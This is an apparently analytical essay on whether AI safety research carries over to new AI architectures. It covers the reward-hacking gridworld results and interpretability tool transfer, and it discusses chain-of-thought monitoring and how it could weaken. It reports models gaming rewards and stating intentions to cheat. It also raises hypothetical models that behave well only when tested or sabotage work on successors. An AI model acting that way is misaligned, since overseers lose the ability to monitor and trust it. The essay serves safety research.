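| Side effects | Knocking over a vase to clean faster | Researchers rarely use the penalties proposed for it |
| Reward hacking | Covering up a mess instead of removing it | Much the same |
| Scalable oversight | Sorting rubbish from lost property while seldom able to ask | Judging work that people may be unable to assess |
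| Safe exploration | Trying out a wet mop on an electrical socket | Hardly arises in pre-training, returns with reinforcement learning |
| Distributional shift | Using office habits on a factory floor | Much the same |

Reward hacking has changed least. Amodei and colleagues called it a generalisation of "wireheading", in which a system takes control of its own reward signal. In December 2025 the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published work on whether language models that grade themselves wirehead. Distributional shift is also still a problem. *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* (Chua, Wang and Yao, 2025) warns that models trained on human feedback often break constraints in situations unlike their training.

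The meaning of "scalable oversight" has changed since 2016. The problem then was that people had too little time to judge everything a robot did, so it could consult them only occasionally. Researchers now worry more that people will be unable to judge the work of a system cleverer than they are, however much time they have. One proposed remedy, which UK AISI was studying in 2025, is to have AI systems debate each other in front of a judge.

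Research on safe exploration mostly stayed in robotics. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes tests in which a simulated robot must reach a goal without crashing into anything. A language model learns most of what it knows from existing text, so it can't break anything while learning it. The danger returns when developers train the model by trial and error on tasks with real consequences.

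The list has lasted well as a way of sorting accidents. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) still uses it, including the cleaning robot example. But the list deliberately covered only accidents and left out security, and attacks on models and defences against them now make up a large share of safety research. Counting how many of the list's questions survive would also miss any that nobody had thought to ask at the time.

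### Side-effect penalties and toy worlds

Amodei and colleagues suggested discouraging side effects by subtracting a penalty from the reward:

reward for the task − *λ* × *d*(*s*, *s*′)

Here *s* is the state of the world, *s*′ is a state to compare it with, *d* measures the difference between them, and *λ* sets the size of the penalty.

The hard part is choosing *s*′ and *d*. If *s*′ is the starting state, the robot will try to stop all change, including changes that people make. If *s*′ is what would have happened had the robot done nothing, the comparison goes wrong when doing nothing means dropping a heavy box. Depending on *d*, a spinning fan can count as constant or as always changing.

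Researchers made progress on these difficulties for several years. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) rewarded an agent for keeping other tasks possible, but only those that would have been possible if it had done nothing, so it had no reason to interfere with other people. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) tested a related penalty, previously used in tiny test worlds, in larger ones based on the Game of Life, a simulation of cells on a grid.

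The usual ways of training chatbots include no such penalty. Many do penalise a model for drifting too far from its original outputs, but that doesn't limit how much the model changes the world. The states of a small grid are easy to list and compare, but for an assistant that sends emails, *s* would have to include what the recipients do next. Chua and colleagues instead use constraints written in ordinary language.

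The test worlds lasted better than the penalties. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) introduced nine small games, each with a visible reward. Some have a separate hidden score for what the designers wanted, while in the others the visible reward itself measures safety. In Boat Race, an agent gets points for crossing arrows on a circuit and can earn them by moving back and forth without completing a lap. The learning algorithms of the time became good at earning the visible reward but failed the tests with a hidden score, as the designers expected, because nothing in the algorithms dealt with such problems.

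Çağatan and Zhao turned the games into text and gave them to four language models without explaining the goal. The table shows average scores for two of the models, using the hidden score where there is one. The maximum scores are approximate.

| Game | What it tests | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Island Navigation | Safe exploration | 46.0 | 45.5 | 45 |
| Boat Race | Reward hacking | 12.7 | 48.4 | 45 |
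| Sokoban | Side effects | 34.8 | 22.8 | 45 |
| Absent Supervisor | Behaving the same when unwatched | 13.4 | 12.3 | 40 |
| Distributional Shift | Coping with a changed layout | −34.1 | −6.5 | 40 |

The models nearly solved safe exploration without any training on the game. On Boat Race, GPT-5-mini got stuck moving back and forth between two squares, while the Qwen model completed laps. Some of these failures may have occurred because the models weren't told the goal. When Çağatan and Zhao told another Qwen model to complete laps, its score rose from −9 to 22, still far below the maximum.

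Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models on four of the games. Training fixed Distributional Shift but not Boat Race, where two of the models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, ended with a visible reward of about 22 and a hidden score near zero. They think the language models never tried anything better because they were competent enough to find the shortcut at once, whereas reinforcement learning agents usually explore too little because they lack experience.

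The question and the test therefore carried over to language models, but the 2017 scores and the explanation for them did not. A model can also get a good safety score by accident. In a game that tests whether an agent avoids being switched off, the Qwen model scored 41 because it misidentified the off-switch as something to collect and walked into it.

### Circuits

In March 2020 Chris Olah, who co-wrote the 2016 list, and colleagues at OpenAI described "circuits" in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. A circuit is a group of connected neurons whose weights show how they compute something. For example, one car-detecting neuron took input from neurons that detected windows, car bodies and wheels, and it responded most strongly when the windows were above the wheels.

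The transformer was nearly three years old when Olah and others published their circuits work on the image model InceptionV1 in March 2020. In December 2021 Olah and others, now at Anthropic, published a method for analysing circuits in transformers, starting with models of at most two layers. They needed new mathematics for attention, which InceptionV1 doesn't have. They found pairs of attention heads that continue a repeated sequence. If B followed A earlier in the text, these heads predict B the next time A appears.

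The question carried over to language models, and so did the general approach of tracing a computation through the weights. The catalogue of car and curve detectors from image models was of little use for text. A popular tool for studying image models gradually adjusts a picture until it activates a chosen neuron as strongly as possible. This was hard to apply to text because words can't change by small amounts. Single neurons that respond to several unrelated things were an obstacle in language models too.

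Researchers are still developing the approach. According to the company Apolo, Gao and colleagues trained small transformers in 2025 with about 99.9% of the weights set to zero, which made the circuits about 16 times smaller. This line of research started on a kind of network that was about to lose its central place, but that does not seem to have harmed it much.

### Mathematics of idealised agents

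The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, tried to do research that didn't depend on any particular kind of AI. From 2013 it concentrated on agent foundations, which covers questions such as how an agent should reason about a world that contains the agent itself, or one that matches none of its hypotheses.

In 2017 MIRI shifted its main effort to a largely secret programme with more engineering. The programme sought a basis for building controllable AI without gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting a neural network's weights. MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) reported that it had "largely failed". Nate Soares, then MIRI's director, could not tell whether the theory was flawed, the problem was too hard or the team had done the work badly. He also thought progress was too slow given how soon powerful AI might arrive.

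MIRI continued to support the mathematical work on agent foundations on a smaller scale, though people sometimes read that verdict as applying to it too. *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* then put policy and public communication ahead of research. It explained that MIRI had lost hope of a technical solution in time, partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more capable than some of its staff had expected. One dissenter wrote in a footnote that research was still MIRI's greater strength.

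*MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* announced that the agent foundations team was leaving. Team member Abram Demski wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that MIRI had eliminated the team and that he had been out of work for over a month. He asked readers to support his research through small donations.

In the discussion under *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, a MIRI employee called the team "a slam dunk at the time" and argued that many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency. The employee also said the kind of AI had never been central to MIRI's case, because any system powerful enough to transform the world would be very hard to make safe. A critic quoted Clara Collier, who had reviewed a book by MIRI's leaders. Collier objected that MIRI reached the same conclusions about neural networks as about the hand-coded systems it had once imagined, even though models trained on human writing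 might absorb human values. The employee replied that such models make the problem worse, because developers understand them less well than hand-built ones.

The change of methods left the mathematics as valid as it was in 2016, but its usefulness is harder to judge. *Agent foundations*, an essay by a researcher in the field, says the field studies powerful agents that do not exist yet, so experiments on them are impossible. If so, the success of language models could neither confirm nor refute the theory. That keeps the theory from becoming obsolete, but it also means nobody can point to a measured result that carried over.

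### Do questions outlast techniques?

Reward hacking and circuits suggest choosing research for its question, because questions last longer than techniques. Preference learning is a clear exception. Its technique became standard in a kind of system that Christiano and colleagues had not tested, and the question behind it changed more than the technique did. They wanted to teach behaviour that people find hard to demonstrate, such as a robot's backflip, while chatbot developers often use the technique for answers that people could have written themselves.

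A change of method can also remove much of a research problem. In 2019, prominent researchers debated whether AI could ever understand human values, according to *No, alignment isn't solved*, an article on the AI news site Transformer. There was no obvious way to teach human values to systems that learned by playing millions of games against themselves. Language models later picked up a great deal about those values from human writing. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a researcher quoted in the article, now thinks present strategies will be enough and has left his safety job. Jan Leike, who worked on both preference learning and the gridworlds, disagrees, arguing that current models are not yet superhuman and the hardest part is still to come. Understanding human values also doesn't guarantee that a model will act on them. Even so, anyone who had spent 2019 working out how to give a game-playing system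 a basic grasp of human values would have seen much of that problem disappear for reasons unrelated to their work.

The rule also depends on how broadly a researcher states the question. "How do we get AI to do what we want?" will stay relevant through any change of method, but it gives a researcher little to work with. "How should an agent measure its effect on a grid?" is precise enough to answer, but few people working on language models need the answer.

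People may have carried over better than either. Leike later co-led a safety team at OpenAI until he resigned in May 2024 (Fortune, 2024), and now leads one at Anthropic. Dario Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive. Evan Hubinger, who was writing about AI safety at MIRI in 2020, runs a team at Anthropic that tests safety methods. But these are famous examples. Demski's experience was quite different, and nobody seems to have tracked what happened to everyone who worked on safety in 2016.

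The same bias affects the choice of research lines. Preference learning is easy to remember because ChatGPT made it famous, while nobody writes the history of a technique that three people tried in 2018 and then dropped. The true rate of transfer is therefore probably lower than these five cases suggest. Commercial demand also helped some work survive. Companies needed a way to make chatbots helpful, and preference learning provided one. No product depended on side-effect penalties, so their neglect may partly reflect a lack of demand rather than a failure to transfer.

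All of this comes from a single, fairly mild change. Game-playing agents, image classifiers and language models are all neural networks trained by gradient descent, and developers kept using reinforcement learning. The shift to language models therefore doesn't show how well circuit analysis would work without weights to inspect, or how well preference learning would work without training by reward.

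## Which present safety tools would carry over to a different kind of AI

The next change of method could be more radical than the shift to language models. The new system might have no attention layers, or might not write its reasoning in words. How well a safety tool would work after such a change depends on which features of the system it relies on.

### What each tool needs

A capability test needs only a way to give a system tasks and see the results. Training on human feedback also needs a training process that developers can direct. Many interpretability tools need activations that researchers can read. A probe, for example, applies a simple formula to a model's activations to extract a fact, such as whether a statement is true. A steering vector is a set of numbers that researchers add to the activations to change the model's behaviour.

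| Tool | What it needs | A change that would disable it |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of capability and behaviour | Inputs and outputs | Hardly any |
| Monitors that check an AI's actions | Inputs and outputs | Actions that no monitor can interpret |
| Training on human feedback | A training process that developers can direct | Behaviour that training can't shape |
| Experiments on deliberately flawed models | A training process that developers can direct | Behaviour that training can't shape |
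| Probes and steering vectors | Readable activations | A system that isn't a neural network |
| Analysis of attention heads | Attention layers | A network without attention |
| Chain-of-thought monitoring | Written reasoning that the system relies on | Reasoning in internal numbers |

The rows are not a strict ranking. Chain-of-thought monitoring needs no access to activations, and it would work on any system that planned in readable text, even one that wasn't a neural network. But it is unusually vulnerable to design changes, because developers could remove written reasoning while keeping nearly everything else about present systems.

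The tools that would carry over most easily are often less informative. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that monitors shown only a model's actions and final outputs did far worse than monitors that read its reasoning. Behavioural tests can also miss a flaw that appears only in response to a trigger. The interpretability survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites work that detected such a flaw from the model's activations.

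However, access to activations does not always help. Barez and colleagues also report that AI agents investigating other models gained no clear advantage from current tools for reading activations, compared with testing behaviour alone. For some tasks, losing those tools would make little difference at present.

### Rebuilding tools on recurrent networks

Mamba and RWKV are recurrent language models, so researchers could use them to test interpretability tools on networks without standard attention. Like the LSTM, they read text in order and keep a summary of it in a fixed-size memory called the state. In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) rebuilt three transformer tools for these models. Their closest comparison was between a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba model and a transformer of similar size trained on the same dataset.

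Paulo and colleagues made steering vectors for seven kinds of behaviour. Each vector was the average difference in activations between answers that showed the behaviour and answers that did not. Steering changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba and 0.2 in the transformer, and it had little or no effect on some behaviours, including refusal. They could also steer the recurrent models through their state, but adding this to activation steering helped only slightly.

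The second tool, the tuned lens, turns the activations at a middle layer into a prediction of the next token. In the recurrent models, these predictions improved steadily from layer to layer, as they do in transformers.

The third experiment tested whether probes could find the truth when a model's answers are false. Paulo and colleagues trained models to answer wrongly when the name Bob appeared in the prompt and correctly when Alice did. They trained probes on easy questions with Alice and tested them on hard questions with Bob. The score is the chance that a probe ranks a random true case above a random false one, so guessing gives 0.5.

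In the task-by-task results, six kinds of probe averaged 0.71 to 0.78 on Mamba and 0.66 to 0.75 on the transformer across eleven tasks. An alarm for unusual activations did slightly worse on Mamba (0.76 to 0.82) than on the transformer (0.81 to 0.85). On two of the arithmetic tasks, the probes did no better than guessing on either model.

This is fairly good evidence that tools of this kind can work on another architecture, although the models were small and the steering effects modest. Paulo and colleagues did not test circuits, which depend more on the details of a network's design. They also had to rebuild each tool from examples on the new model, so the results show only that the methods for building the tools transfer.

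### Whether different architectures learn the same features

Safety tools would be easier to transfer between architectures if those architectures represented the world in similar ways. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for shared concepts. These are separate networks that rewrite a model's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which should be active at once. Ideally, each feature stands for a single concept.

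Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, used sparse autoencoders to compare a small Mamba model with a small transformer called Pythia. They ran both on 10 million tokens of Wikipedia and paired each Mamba feature with the Pythia feature that was active on the most similar set of tokens. They measured similarity as

*J* = (tokens on which both features are active) / (tokens on which at least one is active)

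and called a pair aligned if *J* was above 0.35. By that standard, 99.98% of Mamba's features had a counterpart in Pythia.

The figure is much weaker evidence than it sounds. The best matches all scored between 0.234 and 0.411, and Nagaraj and colleagues based their cut-offs on that range. If two features are each active on 100 tokens, they share about 52 of them at a score of 0.35 and only about 58 at 0.411.

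Nagaraj and colleagues also did not measure how unrelated features score. Two unrelated features, each active on 52% of tokens, would score 0.35 by chance. Features should be active far less often than that, but without that baseline nobody can tell how much of the overlap is meaningful.

Pythia's list of features was also longer than Mamba's, at 32,768 to 12,288, so each Mamba feature had many possible matches. Mamba's shorter list may also explain the main difference Nagaraj and colleagues describe. One Mamba feature responded to times in tables, slashes in web addresses and the hyphen in "K-12", while its closest match in Pythia responded only to the times. The researchers suggest that Mamba's fixed-size state forces it to represent these together, but a sparse autoencoder with too few features could also combine them.

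An earlier study by Wang and colleagues, which Nagaraj and colleagues cite, used a different measure and also found broad similarity between Mamba and Pythia, so some overlap is plausible. Nagaraj and colleagues go further and conclude that techniques such as circuit analysis would probably transfer with high fidelity, but they did not test this.

### Carrying a finished tool to another model

Rebuilding a tool takes time and often needs labelled examples. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this by moving finished tools between 11 language models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. For each of the 110 ordered pairs of source and target models, they ran both models on the same unlabelled prompts and fitted a linear map from the source's activations to the target's. They then passed a tool built on the source through the map and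 used it on the target.

One of the tools was a refusal direction, a steering vector that makes a model refuse requests. Another was a correctness direction, which scores possible answers to a question. Armstrong and colleagues measured how much of the effect of the target's own tool the carried tool reproduced:

recovery = (effect of carried tool − effect of no tool) / (effect of target's own tool − effect of no tool)

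On ARC, a set of science questions, the model Gemma-2-9B scored 64% without a tool and 85% with its own correctness direction. A direction carried over from another model that brought the score to 74.5% would recover 50% of that gain.

The results depended heavily on the prompts behind the map. The last column shows the correctness direction on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions:

| Prompts used to fit the map | Refusal | ARC | TruthfulQA |
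|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 54% | 16% | 77% |
| Ordinary questions plus prompts like those the tool works on | 102% | 88% | 98% |
| School mathematics problems only | 2% | −66% | 15% |

Random directions recovered at most 1% of the refusal effect, so the effect was specific to the carried direction. Adding 16 harmful and 16 harmless requests to the ordinary questions was enough to carry over the refusal direction. Recovery for the correctness direction was only 16%, even though the ordinary questions already included 600 from ARC. The correctness direction works on a question followed by a possible answer, and the map had been fitted only on questions.

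Armstrong and colleagues explain this with a coverage score *c*, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much of the tool lies in directions along which the map's data vary. If the two models' activations correspond linearly on those data, the angle *θ* between the expected carried tool and the target's own satisfies

sin *θ* ≤ *κ*√(1 − *c*<sup>2</sup>)

where *κ* depends on the pair of models and is at least 1. For refusal, the ordinary questions gave a coverage of 0.88. With *κ* at 1, that allows an angle of up to about 28 degrees. Adding the relevant prompts raised coverage to 0.995 and reduced the limit to about 6 degrees.

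Carrying over a refusal direction did not reduce the labelling needed, because researchers could build an almost equally good one on the target model from the same 32 requests. Carrying over a correctness direction had a clearer benefit. With 200 unlabelled ARC questions, the carried direction recovered 88%, while one built on the target did worse than using no tool.

All 11 models are transformers, however, so none of the 110 pairs crosses architectures. They come from five families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Phi and Mistral) that differ in size and training data. Armstrong and colleagues also did not test sparse autoencoder features or circuits. Their method needs only activations from two models on the same prompts, so researchers could try it between a transformer and Mamba, but it is unknown whether the linear correspondence would hold there.

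There is some reason to doubt that tools that rely on a model's activations would carry over. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared transformers from eight families on 800 reasoning problems. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the models' activations scored 0.875 in the layers before a probe could tell whether the model would answer correctly, but only 0.274 in the layers after that point. The models therefore seem to encode a problem in much the same way and then process it differently.

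In a separate check, pairs of untrained models scored 0.864 for similarity and pairs of trained models scored 0.612. Untrained models have learned nothing, so much of the similarity must come from their shared design, which a new architecture might not have.

Usama and Chang also found that a probe for correct answers was right 66% of the time on other models, while always guessing the more common outcome was right 63% of the time. Removing the information behind the probe changed at most 5.5% of predictions. A model doesn't necessarily use the information that a probe can read in its activations. Armstrong and colleagues' refusal results avoid this problem because adding the direction changed what the models did.

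### Diffusion models and mixtures of experts

Barez and colleagues observe that the aims of interpretability research rarely depend on a particular architecture, but its main techniques and findings come almost entirely from transformers. Researchers have adapted steering vectors, tuned lenses and methods for editing stored facts to Mamba and RWKV, with varying success. They still don't know how a recurrent model's state stores information, or how to trace a cause through many updates to that state.

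Interpretability researchers often study how a change inside a model affects the next token, such as "yes" or "no" in reply to a harmful request. A diffusion language model may have no single next token to measure, even if it is built from transformer layers, because it fills in many positions at once and improves the text over several rounds.

A much smaller change, the use of mixtures of experts, has already made language models harder to interpret. In many current models, a component called a router chooses a few small networks, or experts, for each token. Researchers often test what an activation does by replacing it with one from another run and seeing how the output changes. In a mixture of experts, the replacement can also change which experts later layers use, so it is hard to separate the activation's direct effect from the effect of using different experts. Some layers have 256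 experts or more, and the number of possible paths also makes circuits much harder to find.

Splitting a model into experts may also give researchers more natural units to study than single neurons, since *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) found that individual experts specialise in narrow tasks. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a diffusion model with a module that sends every prediction through an explicit set of concepts. Its designers chose diffusion over the usual one-token-at-a-time approach partly because it suited this purpose better. A new architecture can therefore be easier to understand than the one it replaces, though commercial developers would adopt it only if it also performed well.

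### Written reasoning

Chain-of-thought monitoring works because a transformer can do only so much reasoning before it must write some of it down. Korbak and colleagues distinguish between tasks that require a model to write out its reasoning and tasks where it only tends to. Monitoring is more dependable when the writing is necessary, because training could weaken the tendency.

"Chain of Thought Monitorability" says the most severe harms would probably require long planning, and therefore written reasoning, but calls this an open question. It argues that monitoring this reasoning adds a useful layer of protection, and does not claim that monitoring can prove a model safe. Monitoring had already caught models stating an intention to cheat on a task and helped researchers notice faulty tests. The paper asks developers to measure how monitorable their models are, publish the results and consider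 them in decisions about training and release. Those decisions would include whether to go ahead with an architecture whose reasoning people can't read.

Some proposals rely more heavily on written reasoning. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) considers how a developer might use this reasoning in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough. For this to work, the most advanced AIs would have to "keep looking like LLMs" (large language models) with readable reasoning. The roadmap's alternative is to train a second model to translate other kinds of reasoning into text, but developers would then need evidence that the translation was accurate.

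Early measurements were fairly reassuring. OpenAI's *Monitoring monitorability* found that most leading reasoning models were fairly easy to monitor, and that longer chains of thought were easier to monitor than shorter ones. It also found that reinforcement learning had not materially reduced monitorability at the largest scale then in use. In January 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, still warned in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* that developers could easily, through their own design choices, lose the ability to monitor models' reasoning. In March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models chain of thought controllability* described models' reasoning as generally easy to monitor but said this might change.

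By late 2026 the evidence was more worrying. Gould, Ward and colleagues used more than 30,000 questions to test how well leading models reason without written steps. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (Ward, Gould and Woodruff) reports that the length of task models can complete this way has doubled roughly every year.

METR's ordinary time horizon has doubled about every four months since 2023, faster than the horizon without written reasoning, so models still seem to need written reasoning for their longest tasks. But any particular dangerous task has a fixed length, so models could eventually do it without written reasoning. If the horizon without written reasoning were four minutes, a one-hour task would come within reach after about four more doublings, or four years at the present rate.

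In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concluded that models will become harder to monitor as they become more capable. Models that predict text better also reason better without writing out their reasoning, as do models with certain architectural changes. The study's measures of monitorability were indirect, and OpenAI calls them imperfect. But in December, the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported from pre-release tests that several properties that make monitoring possible were weakening. Written reasoning may therefore become much less useful for monitoring even if transformers remain dominant.

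Architecture could speed this up. In September, The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", according to a TechCrunch article quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026). A model with this kind of design can pass its activations through the same layers several times before it writes anything, so it can do more reasoning without writing it down. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) quotes Greenblatt as saying that, if true, this might be "the single worst development for AI security/safety to date".

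A model that reasoned entirely in internal numbers would leave no written reasoning for researchers to read. An LSTM could also carry out a long series of steps in its memory as it reads, without putting them into words. Researchers would have to work out again which steps must appear in a diffusion model's text, because much of the computation happens while the text is still changing. Byrnes's brain-like method would not need to write its thoughts down either. Korbak and colleagues suggest looking for designs that do some reasoning internally but keep part of it visible.

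Developers can help protect written reasoning while models still produce it. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained models so that their written reasoning became more informative about their answers. This restored much of the monitorability that other kinds of training had removed, and it also improved monitorability in models that had not lost any. However, the technique needs a written chain of thought, so it wouldn't work on a new architecture that doesn't produce one.

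### Direct and indirect transfer

Much other safety research would be easier to reuse. Suppose the successor is at least as capable as current language models but not vastly more capable than people, and that developers can train it to do particular things. Researchers could then run today's behavioural tests on it with much the same software. They could also repeat many experiments, such as training the successor to pursue a hidden goal and seeing whether a separate team can discover it. AI systems could do most of the programming, so repeating these experiments might be quick.

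Even some interpretability research may rest on principles that apply to other kinds of AI. A system with broad knowledge needs only a small part of it for any one task. Sparse autoencoders use this by describing activity with a few features at a time, and a similar approach might work on a system with a very different design. Researchers might also translate the new system's activations into the concepts of a language model they already understand. That depends on the two systems having similar representations, and experiments so far have mostly compared transformers with each other.

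Safety work on language models could also help indirectly, because developers will probably use these models to design, train and monitor whatever comes next. Trustworthy models can make the successor safer even if none of the techniques used to align them works on it. A badly misaligned model might instead sabotage this work or pass its own goals on to the successor. Besides not sabotaging the work, the models would need to do careful research where mistakes are hard to spot and admit when they had not solved a problem.

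Indirect transfer is plausible if the change happens gradually inside a large AI company. It would help much less if the break were as sudden as Byrnes expects, because there might be little time to use language models for oversight, and a small group building the new system might not try. Well-aligned language models could also help people build the successor sooner, leaving less time to prepare. If the new system didn't write out its reasoning, a language model monitoring it would have to judge it mainly by its actions, an approach that did far worse in OpenAI's tests.

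The main problem with reusing a test directly is that it may still run on the new system without predicting how that system will behave. Scores on a questionnaire that identifies flattery in language models might be unrelated to how a different system treats its users. In the old test worlds, for example, the Qwen model got a good score in the off-switch game by accident.

Experiments on deliberately flawed models have a similar weakness. Researchers already worry that a flaw they train into a language model may differ from one that develops on its own, and the difference could be larger or smaller in another kind of system. Such a system might also be better at recognising tests and behaving well only during them.

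Safety measures can fail in a new situation or on a new task even when the model stays the same. Chua and colleagues warn that models can break constraints in unfamiliar situations. Barez and colleagues report that steering vectors often work less well on tasks related to the original one, and that no error message appears when they stop having an effect. If good behaviour in one situation is an unreliable guide to the same model's behaviour in another, a link between test scores and behaviour in language models is weak evidence that the link will hold in a different kind of AI.

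But Armstrong and colleagues found that some failures of this sort can be fixed. A refusal direction that recovered only 54% of the effect worked fully once the map included 32 relevant prompts. Researchers could likewise check old tests against the new system's behaviour and adjust them. This would be easiest for common faults such as flattery, because they could observe many cases. They would have few real cases of rare and serious behaviour such as sabotage, so if a test found none, they might not be able to tell whether the system was safe or the test had stopped working.

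## How much effort to set aside for a different kind of AI

Some, but not all, of today's safety work would remain useful after a change of method, and nobody has measured how much. Researchers and funders still have to decide how much effort, if any, to set aside for a kind of AI that may never matter. Economists and military planners have studied similar decisions since the 1950s.

### Three reasons to spread effort

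Diversifying means backing several approaches that are unlikely to fail together, such as testing a language model's behaviour while also studying its activations. Hedging means preparing for a method other than the expected one, such as designing a monitor for systems that don't write out their reasoning. Keeping an option open means committing a few resources now so that you can act faster later, such as employing a few specialists in recurrent networks.

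*Parallel Strategies in Development Projects* (Abernathy and Rosenbloom, 1969) draws a similar distinction for engineers who pursue two approaches at once. The second approach can give them better information for a later choice, keep options open or protect them against a bad outcome. The purpose affects the budget, because an option needs only enough people to restart the work, while a hedge has to produce useful results before anyone knows whether they will be needed.

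### An illustrative model

Suppose the safety field has one unit of effort to divide. With probability *p*, the present method is the one that matters, meaning that developers use it to build the most dangerous systems. A share *x* of the effort goes to the present method and the rest to a single known alternative. If the alternative turns out to matter, a fraction *T* of the work on the present method is still useful. Returns follow a square root, so four times the effort achieves twice as much. The expected benefit is

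*p*√*x* + (1 − *p*)√(*Tx* + 1 − *x*)

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best share for the present method:

*x* = *p*<sup>2</sup> / [(1 − *T*)(*p*<sup>2</sup> + (1 − *p*)<sup>2</sup>(1 − *T*))]

If the formula gives more than 100%, all the effort should go to the present method. With *p* at 0.7 and no transfer, *x* is 0.49/0.58, or about 84%, which leaves 16% for the alternative. The table gives the best share for the alternative in other cases:

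| Transfer (*T*) | *p* = 0.7 | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16% | 50% | 84% |
| 10% | 5% | 42% | 81% |
| 25% | 0% | 24% | 74% |
| 50% | 0% | 0% | 46% |
| 75% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A separate hedge is no longer worthwhile once *T* exceeds about 14% for a *p* of 0.7, 38% for 0.5 and 65% for 0.3. Transferred work also counts as the first work on the alternative, which is the most valuable when returns diminish. If *T* is 25% and all the effort goes to the present method, the alternative gets half of its maximum benefit, because the square root of 0.25 is 0.5.

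Transfer therefore matters as much as the odds of a change. When *p* is 0.7, raising *T* from zero to 10% cuts the best hedge from 16% to 5%, the same effect as raising *p* to 0.82. Two people who agree on the odds can reasonably disagree about whether to hedge if they expect different amounts of transfer. The odds are also very uncertain. Greenblatt's range of 30% to 90% for language models as the main route to automated AI research would cover every column of the table.

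Uncertainty about *T* strengthens the case for a hedge. With *p* at 0.7, a field that knew *T* was 25% would not hedge. If *T* were equally likely to be zero or 50%, the average would be the same, but the best hedge would be about 6%. A small hedge also does fairly little harm if it turns out to be unnecessary. Setting aside 16% when *T* is 25% loses about 3% of the attainable benefit, while setting aside nothing when *T* is zero loses 8%.

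Researchers can also influence *T* by choosing work that is more likely to transfer. With *p* at 0.7 and no transfer, the best hedge raises the expected benefit from 0.70 to 0.76. Putting all the effort into the present method gives 0.79 if 10% of that work transfers. This would still be slightly better than the hedge even if choosing transferable projects wasted 8% of the effort.

### Changing the assumptions

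These percentages depend on the square root, which was chosen for convenience. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) argues that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, the chance of solving it rises roughly with the logarithm of the effort. With logarithms in place of square roots, the best share for the present method becomes *p*/(1 − *T*). At *p* = 0.7 with no transfer, the hedge almost doubles, from 16% to 30%. The hedge stops being worthwhile when *T* reaches 1 − *p*, which is 30%, 50% and 70% for the three columns of the table. Transfer still matters a great deal, but the 14% threshold is not a reliable guide to policy.

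The model also assumes that researchers know what the alternative is. Suppose there are four equally likely candidates, and work on one doesn't help with the others. Three quarters of the hedge would then be wasted even if the present method lost its importance. With *p* at 0.7 and square-root returns, the best total hedge falls from 16% to about 4%, or 1% for each candidate. With ten candidates, the total is below 2%.

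That is a reason not to guess the next design, but we can still prepare for it. Work that applies to all four candidates beats dividing the same effort between them if it is more than a quarter as valuable as specialised work. With ten candidates, it only needs to be more than a tenth as valuable. General work may also help with a design that nobody has listed, but it is hard to keep precise enough to be useful.

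Failure might also be much worse in one case than in the other. If success with the alternative mattered three times as much, the best hedge at *p* = 0.7 and no transfer would rise from 16% to 62%, and some hedge would remain worthwhile until *T* reached about 47%. Someone who cared only about the worse of the two outcomes would ignore the odds and put 1/(2 − *T*) of the effort into the present method. At *T* = 25%, that means a hedge of 43%, compared with zero in the original model. People who think a single catastrophe could outweigh every success have some reason to favor this rule, although following it would also mean preparing heavily for very unlikely designs.

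Finally, *x* describes the whole field. A funder who controls 1% of the effort and sees that the rest of the field hedges far too little should put the entire 1% into the alternative. Other funders might respond by cutting their own hedges, and then total hedging would rise by less than the first funder spent.

### Running several projects at once

In the 1950s, the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, developed a theory of parallel research. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) works through an example that Richard Nelson, a RAND economist, published in 1961. The Air Force wants a new fighter and has several untested designs. Each prototype costs $10 million, takes 20 months, and shows whether its design is good or poor. There is a 40% chance that the design is good and needs another $50 million and 20 months to finish, and a 60% chance that it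 is poor and needs another $100 million and 50 months. After the tests, the Air Force finishes one design, choosing a good one if it has found any.

| Prototypes built at once | Expected cost | Expected time | Cost plus $1 million per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $90.0 million | 58.0 months | $148.0 million |
| 2 | $88.0 million | 50.8 months | $138.8 million |
| 3 | $90.8 million | 46.5 months | $137.3 million |
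| 4 | $96.5 million | 43.9 months | $140.4 million |

Two prototypes are both cheaper and faster than one. If each month of delay costs $1 million, three are best.

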